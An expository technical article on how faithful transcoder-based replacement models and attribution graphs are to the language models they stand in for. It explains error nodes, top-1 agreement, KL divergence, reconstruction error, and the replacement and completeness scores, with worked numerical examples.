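# Faithfulness metrics for replacement models and attribution graphs

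## Replacement models, attribution graphs and the meanings of "faithful"

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs in terms of its internal parts. A replacement model is a copy of the network in which researchers have swapped some components, usually the MLP layers, for a much larger set of simpler ones. Only a few of these are active at a time, and many are easy for a person to label. An attribution graph maps how these simpler components influence one another and the output for a single input. Because both are stand-ins for the original network, findings from them may not hold for the network itself. Faithfulness metrics provide evidence about whether they do.

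Published work uses "faithful" for several of these measurements, which can give different results for the same model. Where the results differ depends on how researchers build the replacement model, so this section explains that first.

### The layers of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable that token is as the next one. Each input token starts out as a vector of numbers, its embedding, and every layer adds something to that vector. The running total is the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions, which in slightly simplified notation are

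$$x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} = x_{\text{pre}}^{\ell} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{\ell,h}(x_{\text{pre}}^{\ell}), \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{\ell+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell}).$$

The attention heads $h$ move information from earlier token positions to later ones. A head's attention pattern sets the weight on each earlier position, and a linear map transforms the information the head moves. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The units between the two matrices are its neurons.

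Neurons make poor units of explanation because most are polysemantic, meaning each responds to many unrelated things. The usual account is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over several neurons.

### Transcoders, per-layer and cross-layer

A transcoder is a sparse network that researchers train to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues it computes

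$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction it reads: the better the input lines up with it, the more strongly the feature fires. Its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it writes. The number of features is far larger than the width of the residual stream. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a study of whether the Qwen-3 language models plan words ahead, used transcoders with 163,840 features for every layer.

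Training minimises $\|\text{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|z(x)\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises feature activation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The standard measure of the resulting sparsity is L0, the average number of features active per token.

A transcoder that writes only to the output of the layer it reads is a per-layer transcoder, or PLT. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper that introduced most of the vocabulary used here, worked mainly with a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Its features also read the residual stream at one layer $\ell$, where $x^{\ell}$ is the stream's value:

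$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}).$$

JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it lies above a threshold and otherwise gives zero. The difference from a PLT is in the decoder. A CLT reconstructs the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ from the features of that layer and of all earlier ones together:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

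With PLTs only the term $\ell' = \ell$ would be there. The training loss for the CLT is again reconstruction plus sparsity, this time summed over all layers:

$$L = \sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors, and $c$ is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, no feature can add more than $\lambda$ to the penalty, however strongly it activates, and the penalty approximates a count of active features. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and an L0 of 88, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million features and an L0 of 235.

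The cross-layer decoder makes graphs shorter. Transformers often repeat and amplify the same information through many layers, and PLTs represent each repetition with a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph of Ameisen and colleagues contained a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. They report an average path length from input to output of 2.3 with CLTs and 3.7 with PLTs. However, CLTs need more compute, because for a model with L layers, a CLT has roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a PLT. The shorter graphs may also be less faithful. In the PLT graph for the same prompt, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction, so if the original model does work this way, the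 CLT graph misrepresents its mechanism.

### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

Researchers can build a replacement model by substituting a trained transcoder's reconstructions for the original MLP outputs and running the whole network from the input tokens to the logits. Attention and normalisation (which rescales the residual stream by dividing it by a measure of its own size) run as usual.

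This is a harsh test because the transcoder was trained only on activations from the original model. In the replacement model, each layer's input contains the errors of all earlier layers, so the features receive inputs unlike any in their training data, and small errors can grow from layer to layer.

Ameisen and colleagues want to understand the original model, so they build graphs from a local replacement model, constructed for a single prompt, rather than from this version. They first run the original model on the prompt to get every attention pattern, normalisation denominator and MLP output $y^{\ell}$. They then hold the attention patterns and denominators constant. At each layer and token position, the transcoder computes a reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, and they add back the error $e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$ as another constant. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method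 to a diffusion model (a network that generates by removing noise step by step), lists the same three substitutions and says that none of them changes the output on the given input.

At the first layer, both models receive the same embeddings, so the stored attention pattern and denominator are the same as those the original computes. The MLP output is $\hat{y}^{1} + e^{1} = \hat{y}^{1} + (y^{1} - \hat{y}^{1}) = y^{1}$. The second layer therefore receives the same input as in the original, and the same argument applies to it and to every later layer, up to the logits.

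This argument holds regardless of the transcoder's quality. A transcoder with random weights would match the original model on the prompt just as well, and so would one that always produced zero, since the constant $e^{\ell}$ would then be the entire MLP output. The constant is computed by subtracting the transcoder's output from the MLP's, so a perfect match on the prompt is no evidence about mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues state that the match does not guarantee shared mechanisms. They compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from it. The constants are also specific to one prompt, which is why Hanna and Ameisen describe the local replacement model as identical to the original "only on the given input".

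### The attribution graph

Freezing the attention patterns and denominators makes everything between one feature's output and a later feature's input linear, because only addition and multiplication by fixed matrices remain. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold inside each feature. A feature's input can therefore be split into contributions from each earlier source, and the attribution graph records these contributions.

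The graph has four types of node. Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt, feature nodes for the features active at each position, and output nodes for the logits of likely next tokens. Error nodes hold the remainders $e^{\ell}$. An error node has outgoing edges because later features read the residual stream, which includes the remainder. Its value is a stored constant, so it has no incoming edges, and the graph does not show what produced the remainder.

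An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the activation of the source times a linear weight. In the simplest case, two per-layer features at the same token position with only the residual stream between them, $w_{s \to t}$ is the dot product of the direction that $s$ writes and the direction that $t$ reads. In general it is a sum over all linear routes from one to the other, some of which pass through attention heads to other positions:

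$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

The Jacobian $J_{\ell \to t}$, a matrix of first derivatives, gives the effect of a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ on the residual stream where $t$ reads it, with all nonlinear parts held constant. For embedding and error nodes, the node's own vector replaces activation times decoder.

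The incoming edges of a feature sum to its preactivation, which is compared with the feature's threshold. In an invented example, a target feature has a threshold of 0.5. One source feature has activation 2.0 and weight 0.6, so its edge is 1.2. A second has activation 1.5 and weight −0.4, so its edge is −0.6. A token embedding contributes 0.1 and an error node 0.3. The sum is 1.0, which exceeds the threshold, so the feature's activation is 1.0. A researcher can trace the 1.2 further back, but not the 0.3, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

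Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In the graph, features for the word "Digital" feed features that promote saying a D in the right place. Features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G, and these paths converge on features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence on the output in the graph. The researchers suspect that its main effect runs through the attention patterns, which the graph cannot show because it is built with those patterns frozen. The graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to that position.

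A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. They then test what remains on the original model, often by ablation (removing a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero). Hanna and Ameisen did this with the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which Qwen-3's 14-billion-parameter model continues with "an". The graph contained features for the word "accountant", which the model had apparently planned one token ahead. Across such sentences, zeroing the planned word's features hurt the models' predictions when the correct article was "an" but made almost no difference when it was "a".

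### Four questions under one word

Someone who calls a replacement model or its graph "faithful" may be answering any of four questions.

"Faithful" can mean that the reconstructed activations are close to the real ones. Dunefsky and colleagues use the word this way when they call the squared-error term in their training objective the "faithfulness loss". They compare activations layer by layer, using inputs from the original model, so an error at one layer can't affect the next.

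The same paper later uses "faithfulness" to mean output agreement. It replaces one MLP layer with its transcoder and measures how much worse the whole model becomes at predicting the next token. This measurement can disagree with the first, because a small error may change the prediction if later layers amplify it, while a large error may have no effect if it lies in a direction that nothing downstream uses. Matching the outputs is harder when every layer is replaced at once, because the errors compound. Work on circuit discovery, which looks for a small part of a network that can carry out a task without the rest, also uses "faithfulness" for a kind of output agreement.

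*How much of the graph comes from features and how much from error nodes?* The local replacement model's outputs match the original model's however good or bad the transcoder is, so a useful measure is how much of that match depends on the stored constants. The constants supply the MLP layers' entire contribution when the transcoder always outputs zero, and none of it when the transcoder is perfect. Real transcoders fall in between, and the figure varies from prompt to prompt.

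One meaning of "faithful" is that the replacement model reaches its answer through the same steps as the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A model could first identify the state as Texas, or it could have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences. The paper's evidence suggests that Haiku does both at once. A replacement model that went through Texas would give the right answer whichever route the original model took. The paper uses the term "mechanistic unfaithfulness" for cases where the graph contains a multi-step effect that may not exist in the original model.

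Ameisen and colleagues group their evaluations under three criteria, which don't match these questions one to one. Interpretability is how well people understand the features and the graph, and average path length measures one aspect of it. It is separate from all four senses of faithfulness, since a graph can be readable and wrong. Sufficiency is the extent to which the graph is enough to explain the model's behaviour. It covers output agreement, which they consider a "hard" test because one error anywhere can spoil the result, and the share of error nodes, which is a softer test. Reconstruction error falls under none of the three criteria; they report it as a property of the transcoder, alongside L0. Mechanistic faithfulness is the question about steps. They distinguish it from whether a component is necessary, because several mechanisms often work in parallel, and a model may use one of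 them even if its output would be the same without it.

A replacement model can match the original model's activations and outputs while computing them through different steps, so the steps need a separate test. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) illustrates this with sorting algorithms. Insertion sort takes each item and slots it into its place among those already sorted. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Both return the same list for every input, so comparing their outputs can't reveal which one ran. With transcoders, even that much agreement isn't established, because it has been checked only on data that resembles the training data. A transcoder that gets the right values through different steps may go wrong on unfamiliar inputs, where an explanation researchers can trust would be most useful.

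According to Olah, the problem of faithfulness arose with transcoders. The earlier tool, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the activations at a single place in the network. It models what the network represents there, so a poor choice of features makes the computation hard to follow but doesn't misrepresent the contents. A transcoder models the computation between one place and the next, and it can get that computation wrong.

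Olah also gives a reason for thinking the divergence has limits. A transcoder has to match the original after every layer, with only a single nonlinearity of its own in between. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the full contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same program. This seems right, though the note is informal and Olah asks readers to hold its claims with low confidence. He also constructs a transcoder that satisfies the constraint but uses a mechanism the original lacks. The constraint is weaker for CLTs, because a feature that reads at layer 3 can write directly to the output of layer 9, and so can supply a value there that the original model computes from its results at layer 8. Ameisen and colleagues concede that even with zero reconstruction error on the training distribution, the mechanisms might differ. They therefore perturb the original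 model and the local replacement model in the same way and compare the downstream effects.

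## An 18-layer model with every MLP replaced: do the outputs match?

The most direct test of a replacement model is to run it without error correction and see whether it predicts the same next token as the original. Ameisen and colleagues did this with their 18-layer research model, replacing the output of all 17 MLPs (the first layer has none) with the CLT's reconstruction.

Top-1 agreement is the share of prompts on which the replacement model and the original model give the highest probability to the same token. It was 50% for the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

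### Which prompts

Whether 50% is a good score depends on the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues took short passages from the non-book portion of the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. One passage ends "to stay and work in her lab over the", and the next token is "summer". They kept a prompt only if the original model predicted the next token correctly and gave it a probability below 80%. The second condition removes tokens that the preceding text makes almost certain, which they call "boring".

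The test set contains only prompts that the original model gets right, so agreeing with it means predicting the true next token. The replacement model's accuracy on this set was therefore also 50%. The test can't measure how often the two models agree when the original is wrong.

The 80% limit makes the test harder because it leaves prompts where the two most likely tokens often have similar probabilities. Suppose the original model gives its first choice a probability of 0.40 and its second 0.35. Their logits differ by ln(0.40/0.35), about 0.13, and an error of that size can swap them. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.005, the difference would be about 5.3. On ordinary running text, where the model is that confident about many tokens, agreement would probably be well above 50%.

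*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gives an idea of how much easier it is for models to agree on unfiltered text. It compares R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a language model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, with the base model, which lacks that training. Scored at every position in 5 million tokens sampled from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the two models agreed on 60.8% of tokens. So two models with different weights can agree more often on unfiltered text than the 18-layer model and its replacement did on filtered text.

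### Compared with what

Ameisen and colleagues ran the same test on two simpler kinds of replacement, one of which used PLTs. CLTs matched the original model more often, and agreement rose with the number of features.

The other kept the model's own neurons but set to zero every neuron whose activation fell below a threshold. A low threshold leaves many neurons active and the model almost intact, but raising it far enough leaves few neurons active and removes most of what the MLPs do. Strong activations are easier to interpret than weak ones, so the researchers marked the threshold at which the surviving neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features. In their wider evaluation of reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability, CLTs did better than PLTs, and both did much better than thresholded neurons.

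A third useful baseline is the model with no MLPs. Attention and the token embeddings can predict some tokens on their own, and those predictions shouldn't be credited to the transcoders. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) included this baseline for a 410-million-parameter model that predicts cell types. Replacing every MLP with a transcoder made the model's predictions somewhat worse, and removing every MLP made them much worse.

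### Top-1 agreement and KL divergence

Top-1 agreement looks at one token per prompt and ignores the rest of the distribution. KL divergence compares the whole distribution. If the original model assigns probability $P_i$ to token $i$ and the replacement model assigns $Q_i$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The order of the distributions matters. With the original model as $P$, a token adds most to the divergence when the original model gives it high probability and the replacement model gives it very little.

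The two measures can give opposite verdicts. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, to which the original model gives probabilities (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and the replacement model (0.50, 0.05, 0.45). Both rank the first token highest, so they agree. But the KL divergence is

$$0.50\ln\tfrac{0.50}{0.50} + 0.45\ln\tfrac{0.45}{0.05} + 0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.45} = 0.40\ln 9 \approx 0.88 \text{ nats}.$$

The replacement model has moved 40 percentage points of probability from the second token to the third, but top-1 agreement still counts this as a match. In a second example with two tokens, the original model assigns probabilities (0.51, 0.49) and the replacement assigns (0.49, 0.51). The top tokens differ, so this counts as a failure, even though the KL divergence is only $0.02\ln(0.51/0.49)$, or about 0.001 nats. For most purposes the second replacement is far better than the first.

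At a 50% agreement rate, many of the disagreements could therefore be near misses, or many of the agreements could be lucky. The confidence filter makes near misses more likely because it selects prompts on which the original model had low confidence.

### Reconstruction error and L0

The usual measure of reconstruction error is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|^2}{\sum_j \text{Var}(y_j)},$$

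where $y$ is the MLP's real output, $\hat{y}$ the reconstruction, and $j$ runs over the entries of the vector. A perfect transcoder scores 0. One that ignores its input and always produces the average output scores 1. Scores above 1 are possible too: Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, got one on the language model Gemma 3 4B by keeping only the most active neurons and making no other adjustment.

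Ameisen and colleagues report a "normalized mean reconstruction error" of about 11.5% and an L0 of 88 for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model. Their largest CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7% and an L0 of 235. These errors are averages across layers, so individual layers may be better or worse.

These percentages are probably FVUs, but the passage that reports them gives no formula. *DifFRACT* uses "normalized MSE" for error divided by variance, which is the FVU. Shabalin and Piotrowski define FVU as "normalized L2 loss" and use that name for the measure in Ameisen and colleagues' paper. Another common choice is to divide the error by the average squared length of the output, $\mathbb{E}\|y\|^2$, which equals the variance plus the squared length of the average output. This is never smaller than the variance, so the resulting percentage is never larger than the FVU. If Ameisen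 and colleagues normalised this way, the FVUs could be higher than 11.5% and 21.7%. A gap of a few points between their figures and another paper's FVUs may therefore come only from a difference in normalisation.

The errors are also larger than the percentages make them look, because FVU is a ratio of squares. At an FVU of 11.5%, the typical length of the error is √0.115, or 34%, of the typical distance between the MLP output and its average. At 21.7%, it is 47%.

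An error figure should be reported with its L0, since a transcoder can usually lower its error by activating more features. The 88 active features in the 18-layer model cover all 17 MLPs, or about five per layer. Enlarging the CLT for that model lowered the error while L0 stayed roughly constant. For Haiku, where the researchers raised the sparsity penalty along with the CLT's size, both error and L0 fell. Other papers count L0 differently. In *DifFRACT*, each transcoder uses between 82 and 605 active features per token on the image side. L0 can also affect other metrics. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the architecture with the worst FVU of four came second on a score for attribution graphs. The paper explains this by the architecture's larger number of active features.

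### How errors compound

The 11.5% comes from a CLT reading the original model's activations, not the altered ones it receives in the full replacement model. Write $x$ for the original input to some later MLP and $\tilde{x}$ for the input at the same place in the replacement model. With per-layer transcoders, the gap between the original output and the replacement's output is

$$\text{MLP}(x) - TC(\tilde{x}) = \underbrace{\text{MLP}(x) - TC(x)}_{\text{new error}} + \underbrace{TC(x) - TC(\tilde{x})}_{\text{inherited error}}.$$

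FVU measures only the new error. The inherited error depends on how much the transcoder's output changes when its input changes from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$. Both errors then enter the residual stream and become part of the next layer's $\tilde{x}$.

How fast the total error grows depends on how each layer changes the errors it receives and on whether the new errors point in the same direction. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 17 layers adds a new error of length 0.1. If the new errors all point in the same direction and earlier errors pass through unchanged, the total is 1.7. If each layer instead amplifies earlier errors by 10%, the total is about 4.1, and if each layer shrinks them by 10%, it is about 0.8. If earlier errors pass through unchanged but the new errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel and the total is about 0.4. Each layer adds the same amount of error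 in all four cases, so an average FVU of 11.5% doesn't determine how often the final prediction will change.

Two parts of the model can also turn a small error into a large one in a single step. If a JumpReLU feature's input is just above its threshold, a slight decrease can switch the feature off and remove its whole contribution. Attention heads run unfrozen in this test, so they compute their patterns from the altered residual stream and may copy information from a different position.

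Each CLT feature writes directly to the MLP outputs of all later layers, so an early feature that fires wrongly can introduce errors into all of them at once. But these direct connections also let correct early features contribute to later outputs without depending on the damaged activations in between, which may be part of why CLTs matched the original model more often than PLTs.

Researchers can separate the two sources of error by replacing only some of the layers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* does this with adapters, which are transcoders that learn how reasoning training changed each MLP. The researchers replaced the first few layers of the reasoning model, the last few, or a single one with adapter layers, and kept the rest. The KL divergence was always lower than with adapters in every layer. They conclude that all of the fully replaced model's errors show up in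 its final output.

They also retrained the adapters without a term of the training objective that they call the bridging loss. The activations inside the model stayed close to the originals, but the KL divergence under partial replacement rose substantially. Evidently, a low average error in the activations did not ensure that the remaining original layers could use them correctly.

One way to address compounding errors is to train all the transcoders together, with each receiving the outputs of the ones before it. The transcoders then adapt to one another's errors, which may make them depend on the training conditions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, report a problem of this kind on a four-layer language model. Their method, which splits up the model's weights instead of imitating its activations, was more robust than end-to-end trained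 methods to differences between the training and evaluation procedures.

### Errors of equal size, unequal damage

Researchers had already found with sparse autoencoders that the size of the reconstruction error does not determine how much a model's output changes. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions and measured the KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions. The reconstructions increased the divergence considerably more than random vectors at the same distance from the original activations did.

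Later that year Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim questioned the comparison. Real activations hardly vary along most random directions in activation space, and the model tends to be insensitive to changes along them. Compared with more realistic random directions, the autoencoder's errors no longer looked unusually harmful. This weakens the claim that sparse autoencoders make especially bad errors, though an error's direction still matters as well as its size.

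The same gap appears with transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that pruned neurons followed by a trained linear correction have a higher FVU than transcoders but a lower KL divergence. Some of a transcoder's improvement in reconstruction apparently doesn't affect the model's predictions.

### Two figures from 2026

Two more recent papers report output agreement that looks much better than 50%. *DifFRACT* tested an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell]. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that store facts about a user between conversations. These two tests and the one that gave 50% differ in almost every respect.

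| Study | What was replaced | Stored errors added back? | Test inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | All 17 MLPs of an 18-layer language model, by a CLT | No | Pile passages that the original predicts correctly with under 80% confidence | 50% top-1 agreement |
| *DifFRACT* | 32 MLPs in 16 of the image model's 57 blocks, by PLTs | No | 512 image prompts | Mean cosine similarity of 0.784 |
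| Mao and colleagues | All 28 MLPs of Qwen-3 0.6B, by PLTs | Not stated | 150 prompts for memory tasks, scored at one fixed position | 98.7% top-1 agreement, KL of 0.0004 |

An image model doesn't predict a next token, so *DifFRACT* compares latents, the compressed numerical form of an image that a decoder turns into pixels. Cosine similarity is 1 when two latents point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The replacement model's latents had a cosine similarity of 0.784 with the original model's. Its images kept the overall composition and object placement, and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Each replaced block has two MLPs, one for the image and one for the text. On the training data, the normalised error was between 0.04 and 0.30 for the image transcoders and at most 0.011 for the text ones. These errors could compound across 16 blocks and four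 rounds of denoising.

However, 41 blocks kept their original weights, and the test has no baseline with the 32 MLPs removed. It is therefore hard to say how much of the similarity is due to the transcoders.

*DifFRACT* also ran the model with the stored errors added back, making the substitution at one denoising step at a time. The similarity was 1.000 when the substitution was at the last step but 0.985 when it was at the first, because later steps amplified tiny rounding errors.

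Mao and colleagues used 150 prompts, 50 for each of three tasks: extracting facts from a conversation, deciding what to do with a stored fact, and answering a question from memory. Their 98.7% figure therefore means that the two models disagreed on two prompts. The larger Qwen-3 models scored 97.3% or 98.7%, which is four or two disagreements.

The prompts were also much more constrained than passages from the Pile. Each ended partway through a structured record, where the model had to fill in a value. The second task permitted only four values: ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. With so few plausible continuations, a replacement model can make sizeable errors and still choose the same one as the original model.

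A more serious problem is that the researchers don't say whether the test left out the stored errors. Their method for building circuits includes them. If the test did too, near-perfect agreement was guaranteed regardless of the transcoders' quality, and rounding in their low-precision number format could explain the two mismatches. A KL divergence of 0.0004 would fit that explanation, though easy prompts might also produce it.

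Mao and colleagues found no sign that the 0.6B model has circuits for extracting facts or answering from memory, and they say the 98.7% figure rules out poor transcoders as the reason. That conclusion needs a test without stored errors, on prompts where a bad transcoder would fail. Shabalin and Piotrowski give some reason to doubt transcoders for this model family, describing the ones they tested for Qwen-3 4B as "weak".

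## Scoring a graph by its error nodes: replacement and completeness scores

The local replacement model matches the original model on its prompt by construction, but the attribution graph shows how much of that match depends on error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues summarise this dependence with two scores between 0 and 1, the replacement score and the completeness score.

The replacement score is the share of end-to-end influence on the output that starts at input tokens rather than at error nodes. The graph completeness score measures single steps. It is the share of each node's incoming edge weight that does not come from error nodes, averaged across nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. This score is unrelated to ablation completeness in circuit discovery, which compares a circuit with the full model after researchers remove the same parts from both.

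### From edge weights to influence

Edges have signs, and a strongly active feature usually has larger incoming edges than a weakly active one. The calculation removes both differences. It takes the absolute value of every edge weight and divides it by the sum of the absolute weights entering the same node:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}.$$

Each row of the matrix $A$ belongs to one target node and sums to 1, except the rows of tokens and error nodes, which are all zeros because these nodes have no inputs. The invented feature from earlier has incoming edges of 1.2 and −0.6 from features, 0.1 from a token and 0.3 from an error node. The absolute values sum to 2.2, so the shares are 0.545, 0.273, 0.045 and 0.136.

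An entry of $A$ covers one edge. An entry of $A^2$ covers all paths of two edges between a pair of nodes, each path counting as the product of its two shares, and $A^3$ does the same for three edges. The sum of all these powers is the influence matrix:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The sum has finitely many terms because edges run only from earlier parts of the network to later ones, so the network's depth limits the length of any path. If $A^{n+1}$ is zero, then $(I - A)(I + A + \cdots + A^n) = I$, which gives the expression on the right. A program can therefore compute the influence of every node on every other with one matrix inversion, without listing any paths.

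The entries of $B$ are probabilities for a random walk that starts at a logit and moves backwards through the graph. At each node, the walk moves to one of the node's inputs, chosen at random with probability equal to that input's share in $A$. It stops at a token or an error node. The entry $B_{t,v}$ is the probability that a walk starting at $t$ reaches $v$.

A graph usually has several output nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues compute every node's logit influence by averaging the corresponding rows of $B$, weighting each by the probability of its token. Their pseudocode multiplies $B$ by the column of logit weights, which, taken literally, gives zero for every node because logits have no outgoing edges. An implementation has to multiply $B$ by the weights from the left to get the average that their text describes.

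### The two scores on a short chain

*Cross-Layer TopK* writes both scores as formulas, for a graph with a single target logit $t$. The replacement score adds up the influence of the embedding nodes $E$:

$$R = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}.$$

Every backward walk ends at either a token or an error node, so $1 - R$ is the total influence of the error nodes. The completeness score starts from $f_v$, the fraction of node $v$'s normalised input that comes from tokens and features, and averages it:

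$$C = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}.$$

The sums run over the features and the logit, the only nodes with inputs, and the logit gets a weight of 1.

One example is a chain that leads from a token through two features to a logit. The two features and the logit each take 80% of their input from the previous node and 20% from an error node of their own.

| Node | Share of input from an error node | Influence on the logit | Influence of that error node |
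|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.20 | 1 (by definition) | 0.200 |
| Second feature | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| First feature | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.128 |
| Token | No inputs | 0.512 | None |

Every node with inputs has $f_v = 0.80$, so the completeness score is 0.80 however the nodes are weighted. The replacement score is the token's influence, $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. The three error nodes account for the other 0.49.

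If the chain is lengthened to six links, with the same 20% of error at each, completeness is still 0.80, but the replacement score falls to $0.8^6$, or 0.26. The transcoder explains each step as well as before, yet about three quarters of the influence on the output comes from error nodes, which nobody can trace back. The completeness score gives partial credit, as Ameisen and colleagues put it, while the replacement score rewards complete explanations.

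### Path length and the gap between CLTs and PLTs

Ameisen and colleagues report scores for the largest dictionaries on their 18-layer model, which have 10 million features each. The CLT has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for the PLTs. These figures accompany a pair of example graphs for a prompt that the model completes with "telephone". Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over passages from the Pile, using 260 prompts for graph evaluation. There, too, switching from PLTs to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change in method, and adding features gave large but diminishing returns.

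The two completeness scores are almost the same, so the two kinds of transcoder leave a similar share of each step unexplained. The replacement scores differ, perhaps because paths through the chain are shorter with the CLT, averaging 2.3 steps against 3.7 with PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues measure path length by cutting off the series for $B$ after a given number of terms and recording how much of the tokens' influence those terms account for. A direct edge from a token to a logit has length 1.

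Treat each graph as a chain of average length in which every node has the average error share. The replacement scores would then be

$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40,$$

which are close to the published 0.61 and 0.37. With a completeness of 0.80 and the longer path, the result is 0.44, so most of the drop comes from the exponent. This is only an illustration. The paper lists the path lengths beside graphs for the Copenhagen prompt, not the "telephone" one, and real graphs contain paths of many lengths with different amounts of error.

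An exact relation between the two scores gives a similar answer without using figures from different prompts. Let $N$ be the average number of steps in a backward walk from the logit. A walk can enter an error node only once, on its last step, and it does so with probability $1 - R$. Error nodes therefore receive $(1 - R)/N$ of all steps. By the formula for completeness, that fraction is also $1 - C$, so

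$$R = 1 - (1 - C)\,N.$$

In the three-link chain, $N$ is $1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44$, so the replacement score is $1 - 0.20 \times 2.44$, or 0.51, as found above. From the published scores, $N$ is 0.39/0.20, or about 2.0 steps, for the CLT and 0.63/0.22, or about 2.9, for the PLTs. A graph with the CLT's completeness and the PLTs' walk length would have a replacement score of about 0.43. If both scores follow the formulas above, longer paths account for roughly three quarters of the 0.24 gap between the two replacement scores.

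The CLT's higher replacement score mostly comes from having fewer steps at which error can enter. This helps someone trace an output back to the prompt, but it isn't evidence that the CLT's steps are more accurate. If the original model uses more steps, the CLT's shorter paths don't match its computation.

### What absolute values hide

Suppose a feature receives +5 and −4 from two other features and +1 from an error node. Its net input is 2, and the error supplies half of it. But the scoring uses absolute values, which sum to 10, so the error's share is 10%. If the feature's threshold is 1.5, it would switch off without the error, even though 90% of its input counts as explained.

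The result also depends on how the transcoder splits its output among features. If a single feature contributing +1 replaces the two opposing features, the net input and the error stay the same, but the error share rises to 50%. A transcoder whose features often oppose one another can therefore score better than one that represents the same sum with fewer features. The error's share isn't inflated in the same way, because each layer and token position has only one error node, and opposing contributions within it cancel before the calculation takes the absolute value.

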